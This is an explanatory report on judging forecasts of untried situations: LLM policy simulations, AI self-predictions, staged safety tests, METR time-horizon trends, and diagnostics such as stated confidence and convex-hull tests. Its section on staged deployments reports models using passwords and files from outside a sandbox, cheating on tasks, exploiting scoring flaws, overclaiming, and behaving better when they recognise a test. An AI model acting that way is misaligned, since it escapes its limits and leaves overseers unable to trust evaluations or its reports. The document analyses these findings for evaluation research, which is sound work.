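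Further training can also help when it has a different goal. Centaur, a model trained on human choices in experiments, predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did on tasks it had not seen. Many of the tasks in the experiments are far from policy, such as judging whether "seaplane" is an English word, and the study did not measure treatment effects. The result makes training a plausible cause of some errors in policy simulations, but it can't show how much of the error training causes.

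### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A ministry considering an untried policy has no measured effect to check a simulation against. It can compare the simulated answers with real survey answers, and may take a close match as a sign that the predicted effect is also right. Li and Ji (2026) tested this inference in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

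Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention told people how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and another asked them to write a letter as their future selves. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by how many trees people earned in a work task. Li and Ji put all three on a 100-point scale. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each participant's profile and, where relevant, the text of the intervention.

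| Method | Average error in a person's answer (points) | Average error in the treatment effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, ordinary prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models, prompt with six real answers | 22.8–25.0 | Worse than the ordinary prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, prompt with steps from a psychological theory | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

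With the ordinary prompt, the language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting treatment effects were about twice as large. The regressions used the same background information about each person, but they were supervised models, trained on people's real answers from the experiment. A ministry would have no such answers for an untried policy, so it could not use these regressions to predict the policy's effects.

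Some of the error probably comes from the benchmark. Li and Ji calculated effects separately for each country and intervention, with an average of only about 80 people in each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would make the measured effect differ from the true one by about 3 points on average. Much of the regressions' error of 4.4 points could be this noise. It also affects the language models' scores, so their error without the noise could be more than twice that of the regressions.

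As with the ships, a model can predict average outcomes accurately and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. Suppose the real averages are 60 without the intervention and 62 with it, an effect of 2 points. A model that predicts 59 and 66 is within 4 points of each average but predicts an effect of 7 points. Another model that predicts 40 and 42 is 20 points too low on both averages but gets the effect exactly right.

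Li and Ji chose a prompt the way a ministry could before trying a policy, by testing which one best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention. The best prompt included six real answers from similar people in the same country and experimental group. It made individual predictions slightly more accurate but worsened the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Gemini's average error in the effect rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2.

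A different prompt, which asked the model to work out each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting their answer, improved the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations. However, researchers choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers would not have consistently picked it. Realism was also a poor indicator of which countries' simulations could be trusted, since the correlation across countries between the error in individual answers and the error in the effects was only 0.10.

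Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to see whether the models' predictions changed with the content. They paraphrased each text, removed its persuasive force, or reversed its argument. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of belief and policy support generally responded sensibly. For example, reversing the message about scientific agreement reduced the overestimate of its effect on belief by about 4.5 points.

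Predictions of action followed no consistent pattern. The bias in the predicted effect on action rose by 3.5 points when Li and Ji removed one message's persuasive force, and fell by 1.3 points when they reversed that force. A planner could run this kind of check without knowing the true effect, but the predicted size may be wrong even if the model's predictions change sensibly with the text.

The models seem to have predicted what people would do partly from what they would believe. Belief and action were only weakly correlated among the real participants (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation, and the prompt based on values raised it to 0.75. That prompt predicted the effects most accurately overall but also exaggerated this relationship the most, so its accuracy may not carry over to other policies. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes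 reduced the error for the message about scientific agreement by 2 points, but increased it for the letter from the future self by 8 points.

Li and Ji found a similar mismatch between realism and accuracy in two further climate experiments with 20,785 participants. But all three of their models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and all the interventions concern climate change, so the errors may be larger or smaller for current models or other topics. The problem with using realistic answers as evidence is more general, because it comes from subtracting one average from another.

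### Forty published policy findings

Predicting the direction of an effect should be easier than predicting its size, and for some decisions it is enough. He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four models about 40 policy findings from economics and social science. He used five different prompts and repeated each question ten times, which gave 8,000 answers. Overall, 79.6% were correct, but the models differed widely:

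| Model | All questions | Questions with three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 51.7% |

The right-hand column is more informative. Fourteen of the 40 questions were yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to 13 was no, so a model that always answered no would have scored 93% on those. The other 26 asked whether the policy had increased the outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

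One of the hardest questions concerned a well-known experiment at Israeli daycare centres. When the centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Only 39% of the models' answers to this question were correct. The models did about as badly on laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The study He relied on found that these laws increase violent crime.

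He concludes that the models' accuracy depended mainly on how intuitive a finding was. The overall figures don't support this. On questions with three possible answers, the models were right 69% of the time for findings He classed as counter-intuitive and 68% for those He classed as obvious. The statistical analysis shows that some cases were much harder than others, but a case can be hard for reasons other than being counter-intuitive. The classification is also uncertain, since three people who checked it agreed only modestly. Many people would presumably expect more crime if more people carried guns, for instance, yet He classes that finding as counter-intuitive.

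The evidence is better for the narrower claim that reasoning helps less with counter-intuitive findings. Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious findings and by 14 on counter-intuitive ones. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. On questions with three possible answers, it fell from 72% to 34% when the prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. The models' overall scores include this misleading prompt, so they understate how the models would do with a neutral question. The drop also suggests that a ministry could put its own expectations into a prompt and get them back as a prediction.

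Asking each question ten times and taking the majority answer barely helped, raising accuracy from 79.6% to 80.5%. If the answers had been independent, each with a 79.6% chance of being right, the majority would have been right at least 96% of the time. But the models tended to repeat the same mistakes, so agreement between runs is of limited use as a check.

He warns that policymakers may receive "confident but incorrect guidance", but the models in this test gave only an answer, without stating their confidence. The study therefore measures wrong answers and their repetition rather than miscalibration.

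Contamination probably raised the scores, because he deliberately chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.2's 96.3% may therefore partly reflect recall. He argues against this explanation on the grounds that accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study, but with only 40 cases, all well known, this is a weak test. GPT-5.2's score shows that a model can avoid a high failure rate on such questions, but not how well it would predict the effect of a policy that nobody has studied.

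### How many real observations a prediction is worth

An error of a few points is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the prediction was. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes expressing a language model's accuracy as an *equivalent sample size*, the smallest number of real observations an ordinary machine-learning model needs to predict at least as well as the language model.

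Suppose a language model's predictions of hourly wages are off by €6 on average. A machine-learning model fitted to 10 workers is off by €7, one fitted to 20 workers by €6, and one fitted to 100 workers by €4. The language model's equivalent sample size is 20. If the ministry can interview more than 20 workers, it will get better predictions by fitting its own model. The equivalent sample size depends on the machine-learning method as well as the language model and the prompt, so it isn't a general measure of how much information about wages a language model contains.

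Gao and colleagues applied the measure to a long-running survey of American households. They gave a language model details about each person, such as age, education and job, and asked it to predict several facts about them. To limit contamination, they emphasised tests on data from after the models' training cutoffs. The predictions of hourly wages were worth only about 20 observations, while those of home ownership were worth about 600. Good performance on one question was therefore a poor guide to performance on another question about the same household.

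These figures are for levels, such as what people earn now, rather than the effects of policies. Gao and colleagues also define a version of the measure for treatment effects. It requires data on people who received the intervention and people who did not. It also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone received the intervention was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.

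The measure could help a ministry decide whether to pay for a small survey or trial before relying on a language model. For household robot repairers, the ministry could interview people in the closest real job and calculate how many interviews would be as informative as the model's predictions, though that number might not carry over to the new job.

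## Hypothetical AI deployments: self-predictions, staged tests and trend forecasts

Governments also have to plan for AI systems in roles that no AI has held. The labour ministry, for instance, might consider letting a language model decide which jobseekers get a training place. It can ask the model how it would behave, watch it do an artificial version of the job, or extrapolate from the trend in what such models can do. Researchers have compared each kind of answer with observations, but these comparisons are less direct than those with ships' fuel use or randomised experiments.

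### Asking the model

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with the choices they made. Each model rated 15 statements about itself from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65, or 77.5% on a scale where 1 is 0% and 7 is 100%. Each model also read 17 short dilemmas, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move, and had to choose one of two options. On average, the models chose the option that favoured other people 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 24 models overstated their altruism by more than five percentage points relative to their choices. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and altruistic choices 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly understated its altruism, at 81% against 85%.

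However, the two percentages measure different things. A model with a final average of 6 out of 7 scores 83%, but it has not predicted that it will favour others in 83% of dilemmas. Harder or easier dilemmas would have changed the gap even if the models had stayed the same. The prompts also framed the answers as advice to a friend, so they show what the models recommend to others. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Advising a friend to wait may be sensible, but it presumably counts as the less altruistic answer.

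Andric uses "overconfidence" as shorthand for a mismatch between self-description and behaviour. The models did not state how sure they were, so the study does not measure overconfidence in the strict sense. It still gives a reason not to choose between models by their self-descriptions, because self-reports and choices correlated at only 0.36 across the 24 models, with a 95% interval (−0.04 to 0.66) that includes zero.

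Researchers can test the model more fairly by asking it to predict the same behaviour they then count, as Andric recommends for future evaluations. If the ministry cares about how many jobseekers the model would refer to a human official, it could describe 100 jobseekers, ask the model to predict that number, and then give it the 100 cases. If the model predicts 90 referrals and makes 66, it has overestimated its referral rate by 24 percentage points.

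Felix Binder and colleagues ran matched tests of this kind in 2024, training models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on records of their behaviour did, which suggests that they used some information about themselves that the records lacked. This worked for simple tasks but failed for more complex ones and for tasks unlike those in the training data, which are closer to a job that no model has done.

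### Staging the deployment

Developers often test a model before release by giving it a simulated job. They write a scenario with invented files and colleagues, connect the model to tools that have no effect outside the test, and record what it does. This measures behaviour directly, but in a setting that differs from real use. A real assignment may last for weeks and depend on earlier conversations, while a test usually fits into one session. Testers also include many temptations to misbehave, because ordinary work would rarely reveal misconduct.

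The rate of misconduct in such a test is therefore not the rate to expect in use. For example, a model might use a forbidden password in 3% of test scenarios built around one. If one real task in 1,000 offers a similar temptation, and the model behaves the same way there, it will misuse a password in 3 of every 100,000 tasks. The test provides the 3%, but the ministry needs another source for how common the temptation is.

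A test can also miss rare behaviour by chance. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without misbehaving. In a service that handles a million cases a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 incidents.

The model may also recognise the test. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model that predicts text uses a prompt as evidence about what kind of world would produce such a text, and that the prompt does not make anything true. In the paper's example, a model reads that someone has left the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that the person went home to their family or, if it knows that the person grew up in the Bay Area, that there has been an earthquake. By the same reasoning, a model shown a ministry's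 computer system with a forbidden password in plain view may infer that the system is more likely to be part of a test than to belong to a real ministry.

One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security reported that month on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But its output more often raised the possibility that it was being tested than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

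cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses further figures from the safety document that accompanied Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal state during automated tests and scored how far it treated the situation as a test. A high score meant that this recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 got a high score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Read literally, recognising a test affected what the model did in more than two-fifths of the transcripts. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or even its direction. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might take more liberties because it treats the situation as an exercise in which nobody can get hurt.

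Test results can understate misconduct if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, recognises 43% of the runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, its misconduct rate in the other 57% is 5.3%. If it recognises 96% of the runs, the rate in the remaining 4% could be as high as 75%. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, so 75% is an extreme upper limit. Still, when a model suspects nearly every test, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

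One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards against misuse. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Four days before this post, peralice had published another arguing that models often keep cheating when they are obviously in a test.

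Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and another Claude model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. A buyer who saw only these results would have expected Fable 5.2 to cheat a third as often. But Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice judged that outside recognisable traps it cheats and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. The post describes these results as very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and the added line was tried on only one trap. Telling a model about a test may also work partly as an instruction to behave well, so the effect of unprompted suspicion could be smaller.

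### Extrapolating a trend

Forecasts of AI capabilities often extend a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's time horizon is calculated. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, but the model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90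 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a horizon of one hour grows to 2^(*t*/*D*) hours after *t* months. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles three times in 21 months and reaches 8 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it doubles 5.8 times in the same period and reaches about 57 hours. After three years, the two horizons are 35 hours and 1,024 hours respectively.

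According to METR's data, the best models in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 7 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, nearly four times as long, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, also based on METR's data. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

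The forecast underestimated progress. A ministry that had treated seven hours as certain in its plans would have been overconfident, even though nobody would have called its forecast alarmist.

Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached just over two hours. Greenblatt also shows that forecasts depend heavily on which period's trend a forecaster extends. The doubling time was about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from a five-hour horizon, a year of growth gives about 17 hours at the slowest of these rates and 33 at the fastest.

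Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Within two months METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But the measurement was very uncertain (the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The change of tasks makes the two figures hard to compare directly, but her January range may prove better calibrated than she later believed.

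### Disputes about the trend

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's graph a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so disputes about the graph matter for policy. One dispute is over the shape of the curve. METR found that steady doubling fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But METR also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling, and that small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings.

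Growth could also speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 29 months instead of 35, a difference that noisy data could easily hide, but twenty doublings take 61 months instead of 140. The doubling times never add up to more than 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. The two curves are another example of model dependence.

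Others question the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat, so no graph can establish that capability itself grows exponentially. This is a problem for anyone who reads METR's graph as a measure of general intelligence, but not for a planner who only wants to know the length of the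 software tasks AI can complete.

The human times behind the graph are also uncertain, because few people succeeded at some tasks and METR relied on estimates for others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If horizons of 1 and 8 hours were really 2.3 and 18.4 hours, the growth would still be three doublings. The rate of growth is therefore fairly secure even though the level is doubtful, unlike in the ship models, which got the level right but the response wrong. The growth rate could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked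 the data to check.

The most important objection for employers is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner, with full instructions and automatic scoring. AI agents do worse on messier tasks. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could do in that time.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference. He estimated models' METR horizons from their scores on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared these estimates with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

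The gap appears smaller at 50% success. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The completion rate had been 23% in March, so performance on real work was also improving quickly.

Naam responds to several criticisms of his comparison, including that the index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would matter more for an 80% success rate than for a 50% one. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%.

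### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They later added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their median dates were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls in 2029.

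The group's later forecasts use several milestones. One is an *automated coder*, AI that a leading company would rather keep for programming than all its human software engineers. Another is a *superhuman AI researcher*, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI, with later medians |
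| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | His median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially |

The spring revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will accelerate. The three researchers therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

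The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

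The event's low forecast probability suggests that the model was overconfident that progress would be slower, although this is only one miss. The observation is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The figure of 1.7 is close to 2^0.8, and the same formula gives only 1.2 for an overall acceleration of 1.3. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

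Lifland and colleagues then reused the model whose forecast had failed. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Fewer than 4% of futures from the most aggressive version of the model met this condition. The new date therefore depends on rare combinations of assumptions in a model whose failure Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May 2026.

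Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Some of them also rely on METR's report, so they are not fully independent checks. The method that gave mid-2028 uses staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high.

The November forecast may also be impossible to score. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies follow this advice and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause.

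## Methods for detecting an untrustworthy answer, and how well they work

Planners who can't compare a forecast with the outcome can still look for signs that it is unreliable. They can ask the model how sure it is, measure how far the scenario lies from the training data, compare several models, or alter the question and see how the answer changes. Each check catches only some bad answers.

### The model's stated confidence

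A planner using a language model can ask it for the percentage chance that its answer is right. Michael and colleagues tested how well such percentages match the real chance, using a task whose difficulty they could control. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the models predicted the age at death. They also estimated the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables.

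The models were overconfident at the one-year margin but underconfident at the 20-year margin, where they stated 81% when the real chance was 92%. The real chance rose by 82 percentage points from the one-year version to the 20-year version, but the stated confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues explain that any noisy estimate of one's own accuracy tends to produce this pattern, in people as well as in models.

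Stated confidence therefore contains some information, and a ministry could use it to decide which answers to check first. But the ministry can't correct stated confidence by subtracting the average overconfidence measured on other questions, because overconfidence depends on how hard the question is.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated their confidence more accurately than the six ordinary chat models. On the age task, the reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average, and the real chance was 54.2%. The chat models stated 66.5% when the real chance was 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

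These results are encouraging for reasoning models, but life tables summarise a vast number of real deaths, and the models may have seen the tables in training, whereas no comparable data exist for a job that nobody holds. Michael and colleagues also warn that in unfamiliar situations a model may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models an exam question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models rated the same answer 18 percentage points more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points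 for the larger Qwen model.

A planner can copy a model's answer into a new message, present it as the planner's own suggestion, and ask the model for its confidence in the answer as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced overconfidence without retraining. It narrowed the calibration gap between assistant models and their base models but did not close it, because most of the gap came from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

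Neither study tested the kind of conditional forecast a ministry needs, such as how employment would change if the government introduced a wage subsidy. The age task comes closest because it involves estimating a probability given a condition, but the condition is ordinary.

### Distance from the data

Another approach is to test the hypothetical scenario itself, without looking at the model's answer. Gary King and Langche Zeng developed two such tests in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). They point out that a model's error range usually widens for extreme inputs, but that the range is calculated by assuming the model has the right form. If the model is a straight line and the true relationship is curved, even the wider range can miss the true value.

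King and Zeng prove that models which fit the data equally well can disagree more as the input moves away from the data. Take two models that give about the same prediction for a typical case. Suppose that, for each unit of distance from this case, the first model's prediction can change by at most *L*₁ and the second's by at most *L*₂. At a distance *d*, the predictions have moved by at most *L*₁*d* and *L*₂*d*, so they differ by at most

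(*L*₁ + *L*₂) × *d*.

If the limits are 3 and 5 points, the two models can differ by up to 8 points at a distance of 1 and by up to 32 points at a distance of 4.

The formula gives the largest possible disagreement, so two models may still agree far from the data. Distance from the data is therefore a reason to suspect an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The proof also requires predictions to change smoothly enough for the limits to exist, which excludes decision trees because their predictions jump from one cell to the next.

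King and Zeng's first test checks whether a hypothetical case lies inside the convex hull of the training data. A case is inside if it equals a weighted average of the known cases, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With many inputs, the hull has too many faces for a computer to list, so King and Zeng searched directly for suitable weights using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The search takes seconds.

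King and Zeng's second test uses the *Gower distance*. For each input, it divides the difference between two cases by that input's range in the data, then averages the results. Identical cases have a distance of 0, and a distance of 0.3 means that the cases differ by 30% of the range on average. King and Zeng suggest counting the known cases that are closer to the hypothetical than roughly the average distance between pairs of known cases. Cases farther away usually provide little evidence about it.

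Suppose the labour ministry scores jobs from 1 to 5 on programming and on manual repair. It has data on five jobs, with scores of (1,1), (1,5), (2,3), (3,2) and (5,1), and imagines a household robot repairer at (5,5). Both of the repairer's scores are within the range of the data, so checking each skill separately would not flag the job. But the two scores of every known job add up to 6 or less, so those of any weighted average of the jobs do too. The repairer's scores add up to 10, which puts the job outside the convex hull of the known jobs.

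The known jobs nearest to the repairer are (1,5) and (5,1). Each matches the repairer on one skill and differs by the full range on the other, so its Gower distance from the repairer is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. The known jobs are also 0.5 apart on average. Since no known job is closer to the repairer than that average, the ministry has no data near the repairer by King and Zeng's rule.

### What the distance tests have caught

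King and Zeng applied their tests to the effect of democracy, which political scientists often study. They used 5,814 country-years (one country's record for one year) and asked what would have happened if each full democracy had been an autocracy, and vice versa. Only 28.4% of these hypotheticals were inside the hull. The share was 53% for democracies that became autocracies and about 18% for autocracies that became democracies.

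Individual cases gave sensible results. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside the hull because the data included similar autocracies, while an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada closely enough. Neither test uses the outcome, so these results apply to any outcome studied with the same inputs.

The tests also flagged a published finding about peacekeeping. In 2000, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis reported that a broad type of United Nations peacekeeping operation made lasting peace after civil wars much more likely. King and Zeng found that reversing the UN's decisions in the data produced cases far from any real ones. They then looked for another model and quickly found one that fitted the data about as well but led to different conclusions. It let the effect of an operation depend on how long the war had lasted.

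Doyle and Sambanis replied that their original model fitted better. King and Zeng responded in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) that most of the available measures of fit did not support this claim. The episode shows that the tests can find model dependence even when a model fits well, but not which model was right, because nobody knows what would have happened without the UN operations.

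When a question fails the tests, King and Zeng suggest reporting the extra uncertainty, collecting data closer to the question, or finding a theory that can justify one model over the others. A researcher can also test the theory on cases nearer the data, or ask a less extreme question. In the example, the ministry could ask about a job with scores of (3,3), halfway between (1,5) and (5,1). That job is not outside the hull, and its nearest neighbours are only 0.125 away in Gower distance.

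### What the distance tests miss

A question can pass both tests and still get a bad answer, because the tests address only extrapolation, one of four sources of bias in an estimated effect that King and Zeng list. The other three are leaving out a common cause, controlling for something that the cause affects, and adjusting incorrectly within the range of the data. The hotel model left out a common cause, the season, so these tests would not have caught its error about the luxury tax.

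Controlling for an effect of the cause can also make a question unrealistic. For example, democracy may raise a country's income, so a hypothetical that changes the political system but not income may describe a country unlike any real one. King and Zeng suggest changing both together if the combined effect is still of interest.

The hull test can also fail when the data are unusual. A single outlier can stretch the hull over a large empty region, so King and Zeng assume that researchers have already removed such cases. A hypothetical can also lie inside the hull but far from any data. King and Zeng think this is rare, and the Gower distance can reveal it.

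Sambanis and Michaelides, in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008), argued that the tests are too conservative. They wanted to count a prediction as extrapolation only if the case could not have come from the population that produced the data. In their simulations, the treated and untreated groups came from the same population, yet many cases still fell outside the hull. The share outside the hull grew with fewer cases or more variables, which they took as a sign of a flaw in the test.

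King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) that researchers almost never know the population. If researchers assume a normal distribution, any number is possible, so no prediction would count as extrapolation. King and Zeng also reran the simulations and found that the distance from each case to its nearest match grew under the same conditions, so the test was detecting a real shortage of similar cases. Ten variables, each divided into ten bands, produce 10 billion combinations, and a thousand cases can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

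King and Zeng are right that such data are sparse, and their reply answers the claim that the test malfunctions. The reply is less useful to a planner whose scenarios all fail the test, because a warning that applies to nearly everything doesn't show which predictions deserve more trust.

### Too many inputs

As the number of inputs grows, a new case becomes less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than 100 inputs, this almost never happens. They conclude that whether a case falls inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will predict it.

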